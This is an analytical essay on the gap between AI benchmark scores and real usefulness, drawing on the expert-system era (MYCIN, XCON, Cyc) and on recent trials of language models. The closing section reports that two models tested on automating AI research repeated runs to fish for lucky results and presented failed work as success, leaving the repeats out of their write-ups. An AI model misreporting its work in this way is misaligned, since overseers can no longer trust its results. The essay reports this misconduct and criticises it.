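Another way to look for brittleness is to change a question's wording or setting, because a system that handles the question only in its familiar form has a narrower ability than its score implies. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked 20 factual questions in three ways, once neutrally and twice with an irrelevant cue added, and collected 20 answers to each version. Every leading model it tested kept to a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half of them did so on all 20. Models given further training on a narrow task were much less stable. Two of these, trained on insecure code and on ways of cheating a scoring system, did not keep to one position on any question.

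Translation caused more trouble. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), models that answered the same multiple-choice questions in two languages chose the same option only 75 to 83 per cent of the time. But the researchers ran each condition once, so some of the disagreement may be variation that would also appear between two runs in the same language. One researcher translated the questions and the other reviewed the translations, and small translation errors could have changed a few answers.

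A system can give consistent answers that are wrong, as MYCIN would have done on cholera. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples in which Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered a problem wrongly but responded very consistently to altered versions of it. In other examples, it answered correctly but its responses varied widely. Researchers studying the effect of wording therefore need to establish first that a model has the relevant knowledge. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) does this by including a model's answer to a question only if the model gets both the original and an independent paraphrase right.

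### Guessing and declining

A count of right answers doesn't show whether a system gives any warning when a question is beyond its knowledge. AA-Omniscience, a test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025), comes closer to measuring this by asking factual questions and letting the model decline to answer. According to the company, correct answers raise the main index, wrong answers lower it, and refusals carry no penalty. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guessed instead of declining when it could not answer correctly.

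The most accurate model does not always have the lowest guessing rate. In one round of results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 per cent, but a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest guessing rate, at 17 per cent. In a later round from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 per cent, and scored 43 on the main index. An index score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones, which suggests that the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If so, Fable answered about 24 per cent of the questions wrongly, which means it guessed on roughly seven in ten of those it did not answer correctly.

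A low guessing rate is not enough either. In the later round, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1 per cent. Suppose one model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest, so it gives 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that answers 30 per cent correctly and guesses on 10 per cent of the rest gives only 7 wrong answers, but it leaves 63 questions unanswered. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and whether the user can check it.

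Figures called "hallucination rates" can also measure different things. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent and, a few hours later, 2 per cent. The figure for its predecessor fell from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. The 2 per cent rate may be accurate for the questions and definition OpenAI used, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model almost never guesses. That would be a mistake if the rate is a share of all answers rather than of the questions the model failed.

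### A measure with three numbers

Testers could describe a system's brittleness with three numbers: its accuracy inside the intended scope, its accuracy on edge cases it should still be able to answer, and how often it refuses cases that need something it lacks, as a cholera case would for MYCIN. Specialists should decide before the test which edge cases the system should answer, because otherwise a developer could declare every failure out of scope afterwards.

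In an invented example, a hospital compares two programs that recommend drugs for meningitis. It tests each program on 200 ordinary cases and 100 edge cases, such as patients who also have a second disease. Specialists have decided in advance that a program should be able to answer 60 of the edge cases and should hand the other 40 to a physician.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inside the scope, out of 200 | 170 (85%) | 160 (80%) |
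| Correct at the edge, out of 60 | 33 (55%) | 30 (50%) |
| Warranted refusals, out of 40 | 4 (10%) | 34 (85%) |

A benchmark of only ordinary cases would put Program A five points ahead, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.8 points, so chance could easily explain it. In the 40 cases meant for a physician, however, Program A recommended drugs 36 times and Program B only 6 times. Even with so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the refusal rates are far apart, at roughly 3 to 24 per cent for A and 70 to 94 per cent for B. Both programs were also 30 points less accurate on edge cases than on ordinary ones, which the hospital could not have found by testing only ordinary meningitis cases.

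The hospital needs all three numbers, because a program that refused every case would have a perfect rate of warranted refusals. Its accuracy would be zero, as long as the testers counted needless refusals as failures. The guessing rate on AA-Omniscience resembles the refusal figure, but it covers only the questions each model failed, so the set differs from model to model. Drawing up the list in advance would allow every system to be tested on the same questions.

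Nobody can draw up such a list for everything a general-purpose language model might meet. A company that uses one for a single job, such as answering customers' questions about insurance, can at least say what the job includes and collect cases that fall just outside it. It should ask someone other than the system's designers to choose these cases, because the designers are likely to think of the ones they have already prepared for. McCarthy, who asked what MYCIN lacked, had not written its rules.

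## Correct answers, actual use and reported savings

Claims about expert systems often failed to distinguish between correct answers on test cases, adoption by users, and net benefit, meaning what users gain minus everything the system costs them. A program that answers correctly inside its field and declines sensibly outside it helps nobody if people don't use it. Even a program people use every day can lose them money if it costs more to maintain than it saves. MYCIN gave good answers but had no regular users. XCON had users in all of DEC's American assembly plants and very probably paid for itself, although the published savings figures seem to come from DEC.

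### Why physicians never used MYCIN

Despite MYCIN's good scores, no ward ever used it routinely. Its builders explain why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, and most of their reasons are unrelated to the quality of its advice.

The team had data on antibiotic use that showed a need for such a program. But most physicians seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, and the team doubted that they would make an extra effort to ask a computer.

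To consult MYCIN, a physician had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of these answers only copied laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The team considered linking MYCIN to those computers but lacked the resources. MYCIN also ran on a shared research machine that could not serve physicians reliably. When the machine was busy, users waited between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour. At that pace, each of the 43 questions in the sample consultation would have taken between 40 and 85 seconds.

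Backward chaining made the wait more annoying. The builders had chosen it partly so that MYCIN would not need to understand free English, since physicians could answer its questions in one or two words. But a physician who knew the crucial fact about a patient could not enter it until MYCIN asked. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, wrote an addition called BAOBAB that accepted a description of the patient at the start. It never worked well enough to become part of the program.

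MYCIN's knowledge also went out of date. Two of its infectious-disease specialists were leaving Stanford, and it was hard to raise money to extend a program that already looked competent. The computer scientists had found weaknesses in its design and preferred to work on them in a new system. From late 1978 they kept MYCIN only for demonstrations and student projects, so the article with its best test results appeared after development had stopped. Within five years a new group of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN had no rules about them.

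These reasons are the builders' predictions, because physicians never had the chance to reject MYCIN. The program was fully operational, and the team could have tried it on a ward with little extra work, but they expected it to fail there. They were probably right that an hour-long consultation would fail, but that doesn't tell us how many physicians would have accepted the delay for a difficult patient.

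The builders had also believed that physicians would accept a program that could explain its reasoning, as MYCIN could. Physicians the team surveyed in 1980 rated explanation as the most important requirement for a program that gives medical advice. Explanation was evidently not enough for acceptance, and the same survey drew attention to ease of use and access.

### A program that replaced a form

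The Stanford group chose its next medical problem with these obstacles in mind. ONCOCIN advised physicians on chemotherapy for patients enrolled in experimental treatment plans, and a Stanford cancer clinic began limited use of it in May 1981. The designers started by studying how information moved through the clinic. They showed physicians mock-ups of the screen and revised them until everyone was satisfied.

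Physicians in the clinic already had to fill in a flow sheet by hand for every visit. ONCOCIN's screen looked like that sheet, and physicians could enter the data in any order on a special 21-key pad. A separate program worked out the treatment as the physician typed, so its recommendation was usually ready when the physician finished. The physician could accept or change it. The system also printed the progress notes and the list of tests to order. A session took five to seven minutes, and new users needed half an hour of training.

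ONCOCIN had an easier task than MYCIN in one respect, because written treatment plans already contained most of the knowledge it needed. Designing it took 29 people. Its use in the clinic did not show that it helped patients or even improved the records. The group was still investigating whether physicians filled in the flow sheet more completely when they used ONCOCIN.

### From oracle to assistant

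By 1990 some builders of medical expert systems were criticising the idea of a program that takes in a case and gives a diagnosis. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that this model had helped to keep such programs from spreading. Randolph Miller had led the 1982 test of INTERNIST-1. He and his colleagues had since redesigned that program as QMR, in which the physician controlled the session and used the program for support. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, the redesign reflected their belief that the oracle should be "laid to rest".

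*Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with three other commercial programs on 105 difficult cases involving real patients, which ten expert clinicians had summarized. The researchers entered the cases into each program using the vocabulary its developer supplied, and the program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each case.

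The correct diagnosis appeared on the lists in 52 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the program, and no program was best on every measure. Only 19 to 37 per cent of the diagnoses on an average list were relevant, so a user would have had to discard most of them. On average, each program missed more than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable. But each suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts judged relevant but had not thought of themselves.

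Those numbers would be poor for a program meant to give the diagnosis itself, but they are more encouraging for one meant to assist a physician. A stuck physician who can recognise two good ideas among the bad ones may gain a lot from them. But Berner and colleagues tested the programs without physicians using them, so they could not measure how often a user would pick out the right idea or how long it would take.

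Miller (1994) wrote in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that diagnostic systems, many of them simple, had become common, so it would also be unfair to say that computers had failed in medical diagnosis. Miller complained that articles often began by remarking that none of these systems was in widespread use, which Miller considered true of any single diagnostic program but misleading.

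### XCON in the factory

Most computer makers sold a few standard systems, but DEC let customers choose from a long list of options, and most orders were unique. Employees called technical editors worked out each configuration by hand. DEC's staff already recognised this as a problem, and the company had tried several times to automate the work and failed. XCON, then still called R1, took over part of this existing job and produced diagrams that the factory already needed.

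The number of rules in XCON grew for almost all of its history. The table combines counts from John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981), Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, Soloway and colleagues' *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), and the 1986 count by Bobrow and colleagues. Polit was a member of DEC's AI staff.

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Demonstration version, correct on simple orders |
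| September 1979 | about 750 | Extended for complex orders |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten in a newer language, with redundant rules removed |
| December 1980 | about 850 | Able to handle incomplete orders, special customers and floor plans |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | In use for all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1986 | about 3,500 | In use for several further tasks |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half of the rules changing every year |

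The often-quoted figure of 480 rules for the first release covers only those about configuration and omits the program's more general rules.

In April 1979, McDermott guessed that the demonstration version contained about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later the system had three times as many rules, because special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. He had underestimated the remaining work, as would anyone else who judged it by the demonstration.

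DEC tested the program in October and November 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes. If each mistake was in a different order, 38 of the 50 configurations (76 per cent) were right, just above the 75 per cent that McDermott had promised. All but two of the mistakes concerned details finer than the technical editors normally worked out, so at least 48 configurations were good by the editors' usual standard. The experts were impressed, and people at DEC expected the program to configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly soon.

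Between May and December 1980, factory supervisors filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The problems divided fairly evenly into five classes: incorrect component descriptions, incorrect rules, missing rules, data-entry errors, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Only the first three were faults in the program or its database. If each report covered one problem and no faults went unreported, these faults affected about 24 per cent of orders (three-fifths of 40 per cent), and the program got about 76 per cent of orders right.

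That is the same share as in the test. The exact match is partly luck, because orders grew more complex during those months while the team kept adding rules. Still, it suggests that DEC's test had measured the program's accuracy fairly well, and that people were disappointed because of what they had forecast from the result. McDermott and an engineer at DEC had fixed the 12 mistakes, but the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and each new kind could expose another gap.

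One complaint concerned configurations that were correct. When an order lacked a necessary part, the program added it, which was one of the main reasons for building the program. The factories could not use these configurations, because they preferred to assemble what the customer had ordered while someone called to ask about the missing parts. About 20 per cent of orders were incomplete. McDermott and two DEC employees changed the program to configure such orders twice, with and without the missing parts. Testing whether the configurations were correct would not have revealed this problem.

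DEC kept the program despite these troubles, and by 1986 it was handling nearly all VAX-11 orders. McDermott thought it survived partly because a few managers worked hard to keep colleagues from expecting too much. In 1981 he was already worried that its supporters did not realise it would always make some mistakes.

### The people who kept XCON running

A working expert system needed a permanent staff. DEC planned a group of 12 for R1's first full year: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain the rules and three to fit the program into the company's procedures. Polit reports that the group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could maintain the program alone. DEC later set up a scheme to train new maintainers in about a year, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

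Polit considered maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. The 1987 figures show why. If half of 6,200 rules changed every year, DEC's staff changed about 3,100, or roughly 12 every working day. DEC kept introducing new products and options, and a configuration program that did not cover them would soon have been useless. Soloway and colleagues describe XCON's performance as satisfactory but say the program was becoming increasingly hard to change. DEC responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and writing a successor to XCON in it.

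By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Haigh takes that number from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989) by Barker and O'Connor, who belonged to DEC's own expert-systems team. Dennis O'Connor had been R1's principal sponsor in the company since 1979 and had an interest in presenting the programs as a success. This makes the number more believable, since reporting such a large maintenance staff would not help to sell them.

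### Who calculated the savings

The usual figure for XCON's savings is $40 million a year. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* attributes it to DEC, which "boasted" that XCON and a related system together saved more than that. The related system was probably XSEL, which helped sales staff choose components and passed the order to XCON. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gave $25 million a year for XCON alone. The difference might be due to the related system's savings, growth between two dates, or a different method of counting.

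Neither account explains how the savings were calculated. The amount depends on what DEC would have done without XCON, and it had several alternatives. It could have hired more technical editors, sold more standard systems or tried again to write a conventional program. The savings would look larger if XCON were compared with hiring many more editors than if it were compared with selling more standard systems. To check the $40 million figure, an outside accountant would also have needed to know whether it included sales that DEC attributed to faster delivery, and whether DEC had already deducted the cost of upkeep.

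### Net benefit worked out

The following formula gives the yearly net benefit of a system:

net benefit = savings − upkeep − running costs − (development cost ÷ years of use)

The table applies it to DEC. Only the savings, the number of staff and the person-years of development come from published accounts. The other amounts are assumptions, chosen to be round and plausible for the late 1980s.

| Item | Per year | Basis |
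|---|---|---|
| Savings | $40.0 million | DEC's figure for two systems, assumed to be before any costs |
| Upkeep | $5.9 million | 59 staff, at an assumed $100,000 each with overheads |
| Running costs | $3.0 million | Assumed, for computers, users' time and correcting errors |
| Development | $1.0 million | 50 person-years at an assumed $100,000, spread over an assumed five years |
| Net benefit | $30.1 million | |

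The net benefit stays positive under large changes in the assumptions. If every employee cost twice as much, it would still be $23.2 million. With Time's figure for savings, it would be $15.1 million. DEC would have broken even at savings of $9.9 million, about a quarter of what it claimed. The calculation is also biased against XCON in one respect, because it subtracts the upkeep of all DEC's internal expert systems from the savings of only two. So XCON very likely paid for itself, even if DEC exaggerated the savings a good deal.

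By the same arithmetic, a smaller company could lose money on a program like XCON. A manufacturer with a tenth of DEC's orders but an equally varied and fast-changing range of products might have a tenth of DEC's savings and running costs, or $4 million and $0.3 million. But the number of rules depends mainly on the products rather than the number of orders, so upkeep and development would cost as much as they did at DEC. The company would lose about $3.2 million a year, even if the program was as accurate as XCON and employees used it just as willingly.

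### People who consult a language model about symptoms

Language models have removed some of the obstacles that kept physicians from using MYCIN. A user can describe a problem in ordinary English, in any order, and get an answer in seconds. Hundreds of millions of people use them, so adoption is no longer in doubt. It is less certain that a model that answers test questions well will help its users make good decisions.

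*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, then had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally turn to at home, such as a search engine.

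| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the fourth group. Most of the loss happened in the conversation, where participants often left out symptoms that mattered and did not always adopt the right condition when the model named it among several. The four diagnostic programs of 1994 would have posed a similar problem to anyone who could not tell their good suggestions from their bad ones.

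The participants were pretending to be ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or ask more questions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting users to mention the missing symptoms, though only another trial with ordinary users could measure by how much. Still, the study shows that a model's score of 95 per cent on written cases does not imply that the people who consult it will do nearly as well.

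Trained users with a tool that fits their work have done better. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. A language model reviewed clinicians' notes as they wrote them and interrupted only when it found a likely mistake. It was connected to the patient's record and took clinicians almost no extra time, as MYCIN's builders had wanted for their own program. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' own reports of how they felt did not differ significantly between the groups, and OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study. In breast screening, a large Swedish randomised trial also found that radiologists detected more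 cancers with AI.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested hands-on work rather than written advice. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, one that could use language models and the internet and one that could use only the internet. Participants attempted biology tasks in a laboratory over several weeks.

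Of the people with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone. That is about four people against five, far too few to establish that the models made no difference. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that the models multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

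The result from Hong and colleagues therefore does not support the claim that the models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not show that the models were useless either. It also applies only to the models of that time.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

AI companies report productivity gains most often in programming, which is also where mistaken impressions of time saved are best documented. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities.

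Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. For tasks that allowed it, most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic models that were then among the best. The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer.

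For a task that would have taken an hour without AI, the programmers expected to take about 46 minutes with it, afterwards thought they had taken 48, and actually took 71. They knew their projects very well, which left less for the AI to add, and its code often did not meet the projects' high standards. The finding does not apply to all programmers, but it is a strong reason for caution about surveys in which employees estimate their own savings. DEC's $40 million figure could contain the same kind of error if it was based on managers' estimates of time saved. The figure would be much more reliable if DEC had counted editors, delayed deliveries and missing parts before and after XCON.

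In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, and it published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original group now finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Newly recruited programmers were 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower.

METR thought that these numbers probably understated the gain. Some programmers no longer wanted to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, presumably ones on which they expected AI to help most. Widespread adoption had made the benefit harder to measure. The programmers' reluctance is some evidence of a benefit, but the first trial had shown that people could enjoy using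 AI while misjudging its effect on their speed.

Gains have been clearer in other kinds of work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support employees as a company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The number of problems they resolved per hour rose by 15 per cent on average. Less experienced employees became both faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. That pattern fits METR's first result, since the programmers in that study were all experts on their own projects. The customer-support study counted resolved problems instead of asking employees how much time they thought they had saved.

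### When AI writes most of the code

The share of a company's code that AI writes measures adoption, although it is popular as a measure of progress. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 30 spent on programming and the rest on choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results. If AI makes the programming three times as fast, the programming takes 10 days and the whole project takes 80. The team works 1.25 times as fast, even if AI writes all the code.

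According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, similarly reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. An internal index of its models' capabilities had kept rising steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above that trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

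This admission deserves some weight, because an AI company has more to gain from announcing that its tools speed up research. But a steady index does not prove that AI contributed nothing. Progress might have slowed without AI as the remaining problems became harder, and the index does not separate AI's contribution from the effect of harder problems.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different account the following month. In an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI helped the laboratory finish and release models sooner without making each one much better than the trend predicted, or if the newest models had begun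 to make a difference too recently to show in the October figures. The index is still the better evidence on whether AI was already speeding up the growth of capabilities, and in October it had not yet shown a speedup.

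## From success in one domain to claims about all

XCON's savings came from one task in one company, and a bank or an insurer had no use for its rules. To sell shells to such buyers, companies had to persuade them that the same method would work in their fields. The case for this had three premises and a conclusion:

1. Expertise consists mainly of knowledge, not of unusual powers of reasoning.
2. Knowledge engineers can draw this knowledge out of specialists and write it as rules.
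3. One inference engine can apply the rules of any field.
4. Therefore, a company can automate any expertise by filling a shell with the right rules.

PUFF, which engineers had built quickly on MYCIN's engine, seemed to confirm all three premises. Other projects fitted the argument less well.

### Where each premise failed

The third premise, about the engine, was only partly true. EMYCIN suited problems like MYCIN's, in which a program asks about a case and chooses among known possibilities. DENDRAL had to search an enormous number of possible molecules quickly, so its builders wrote much of its chemistry directly into Lisp procedures. Pride, the copier-design program at Xerox, stored a design as goals, methods and constraints, with advice on what to change when a constraint failed. Bobrow and colleagues described programs like MYCIN as sharply focused on a single task. Some researchers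 were working on programs, such as Sophie, that reasoned from the principles of a subject and might have carried over to other fields. Sophie could work out how a faulty device would behave, but such programs were usually too slow for anything except research.

The engine and the rules were also only part of a finished product. The first version of the Dipmeter Advisor, which the oil-services company Schlumberger built to help with petroleum exploration, had 245 kilobytes of Lisp code that worked with another 450 kilobytes in Fortran, a conventional programming language. Even if all the Lisp had been engine and rules, that would have been only about a third of the code.

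Pride was also evidence against the second premise, that system builders could get the knowledge by interviewing specialists. At Xerox the knowledge was spread over many people. Some engineers could produce a plausible design but could not analyse whether it would work, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. The Pride team therefore relied on one consultant for design and another for analysis.

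MYCIN's advice on cholera is evidence against the first premise, at least if "knowledge" means what specialists know about their own field. A knowledge engineer who asks for rules about antibiotics may never hear about dehydration. Expertise also includes observation, which most expert systems left to their users. PROSPECTOR needed a geologist to examine the rocks, and its score for one region depended heavily on which geologist examined them.

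Selling an empty engine was not foolish in itself. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* compares shells with relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories and reached the market at about the same time. Databases are also sold empty, yet Oracle became one of the world's most successful companies by selling them. One likely reason for the difference is that customers already had records to put in a database, while the rules for a shell were still in people's heads.

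### Tasks for which the argument held

The argument worked best for bounded, stable tasks with agreed answers. PUFF worked mostly from the measurements of one laboratory instrument. ONCOCIN's designers could take most of its knowledge from written treatment plans, which also defined the right treatment. XCON chose parts from a catalogue, and assembly at the factory soon showed whether they fitted together.

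XCON's task was not stable, but DEC had enough orders to pay for the upkeep. MYCIN's task was bounded but had no agreed answers, as the disagreements among the meningitis evaluators showed. Plenty of useful work in offices and factories is stable and bounded and has agreed answers. Promoters overclaimed when they treated such work as typical of everything professionals do.

### Japan's project and Feigenbaum's campaign

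In the early 1980s, the claim that expert systems would work everywhere became part of national policy. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry planned the three-phase Fifth Generation project to produce new hardware and AI software for Japanese society in the 1990s, including programs that people could address in ordinary language. Garvey writes that the planners consulted Feigenbaum and drew loosely on his expert systems.

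Feigenbaum gave an invited speech in Tokyo in 1981, when the Japanese announced the project. He praised its prospects and called for more international collaboration. After returning home, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project. He and McCorduck argued in their book that knowledge would soon matter more to a country's wealth than raw materials, and that Japan had to dominate the knowledge industry because it had few raw materials. They also argued that the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

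Garvey points out that a threat can lead people to accept a claim about a technology, just as a promise can. Anyone who feared that Japan would use expert systems to dominate the world economy had already accepted that these systems could transform most industries, a claim that still needed evidence.

Japan's $500 million project prompted a larger response abroad. Thirteen American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year, $1 billion programme. Britain's Alvey programme had $500 million, and Europe's ESPRIT had $1.5 billion over five years. The three government programmes together had six times the Japanese budget, although much of the European money went to computing research outside AI. Feigenbaum later said that his book had "a huge influence" on Strategic Computing because it won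 over congressional staff. He had an interest in saying so, but Garvey also says the campaign played a large part in the American response.

The Japanese project built experimental parallel computers for logical inference, but Japan did not come to dominate world industry through AI. American computer scientists later called the project a failure. It did not become the threat Feigenbaum had described, but the Japanese had never planned it as one. Garvey complains that nobody judged the Western programmes as strictly. He quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered that programme a success because "We've got the money."

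### What Strategic Computing promised and delivered

DARPA promoted Strategic Computing to Congress by promising direct military applications. It planned a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers were fast enough, so it also spent heavily on faster hardware. But faster hardware would help only if the methods already worked outside the laboratory.

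The land vehicle was a severe test of that assumption. MYCIN and PROSPECTOR had relied on people to look at the patient or the rocks and type in what they saw, but the vehicle had to detect the road itself, whatever the light and weather. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987, but Navlab, a related project it had funded at Carnegie Mellon, became an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

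*How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that speech recognition made good progress while the programme's other projects disappointed. Anyone can compare a speech recognition program's transcript with what the speaker said, which makes it easier to tell which methods are working. Federal budget cuts also reduced what DARPA attempted, so faulty assumptions about AI do not fully explain the disappointment.

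### Cyc, the insiders' answer to brittleness

Some researchers recognised that expert systems did not transfer well and tried to fix the cause. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described two bottlenecks: brittleness and the labour of adding knowledge. Their Cyc project at MCC was meant to relieve both with a single very large knowledge base of facts and common sense.

They reasoned that people facing an unfamiliar problem fall back on more general knowledge or on an analogy with something they know better. A doctor who is stuck might think of an infection as an invading army. If Cyc had a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, it could suggest creating one and fill in most of the details itself. The same knowledge would also make new entries quicker to write. Expert-system engineers already saved time by copying a similar rule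 and editing it, and a bigger knowledge base would more often contain something close enough to copy.

But one of Lenat and colleagues' own examples shows how much work a simple fact could take. An encyclopedia article mentioned that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. The team found six possible meanings. The wings might be short compared with a metre rule, for instance, or short compared with other parts of the bird. The article meant that grebes' wings were small relative to their bodies, compared with those of other water birds. The team created a separate kind of entry for each meaning.

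Lenat and colleagues planned to build the knowledge base over ten years. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that Lenat estimated the work would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, Cyc was supposed to know enough to learn the rest from books and newspapers. Lenat and colleagues wrote that the test of solving problems by analogy would come once Cyc had enough specific knowledge. The project's sponsors therefore had no early way to distinguish slow progress from failure, because anyone could blame a poor result on missing facts.

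Cyc never became able to take over its own learning. The project moved to a private company in 1994, and its knowledge base eventually grew to 30 million rules, 60 times the half a million facts Lenat had once hoped would be enough, though a rule and a fact are not quite the same unit. Haigh suggests that Cyc may have fallen short partly because a single consistent knowledge base was impossible to build. He also writes that MCC gave Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million. If those figures apply to Cyc alone, and not to the whole consortium, a shortage of labour cannot explain the result.

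Lenat and colleagues were right that programs needed broad general knowledge. Language models later acquired it by training on enormous amounts of text, which is close to the step Lenat had planned to do last.

### From benchmark scores to the work of an AI researcher

Claims about whole occupations now often start from benchmark results. AI research is a good test case, since AI companies want to automate it and already use AI for much of their programming. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, relies partly on METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Clark reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, a roughly 1,400-fold increase.

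This is strong evidence of rapid progress on the kinds of task METR uses, but AI research also includes deciding what to try and recognising when an idea has failed. METR (2026) did not consider its own figures for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a robust measurement, and did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

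The research group Epoch AI tested models more directly, on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In an earlier and smaller attempt, AI had failed every task. The 65 per cent score means that the models met about two-thirds of the graders' criteria, not that they could take over 65 per cent of the jobs. A person would still have to find and fix what they got wrong.

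### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI also tested whether models could make a discovery in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

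On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it also slowed training, and for the same training time, the part of the method that counted achieved only 15 per cent. Sol seems to have got that far by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models wrote up their work as though it had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had built on. A laboratory that relied on such reports would have to check every result, losing some of the time the models had saved.

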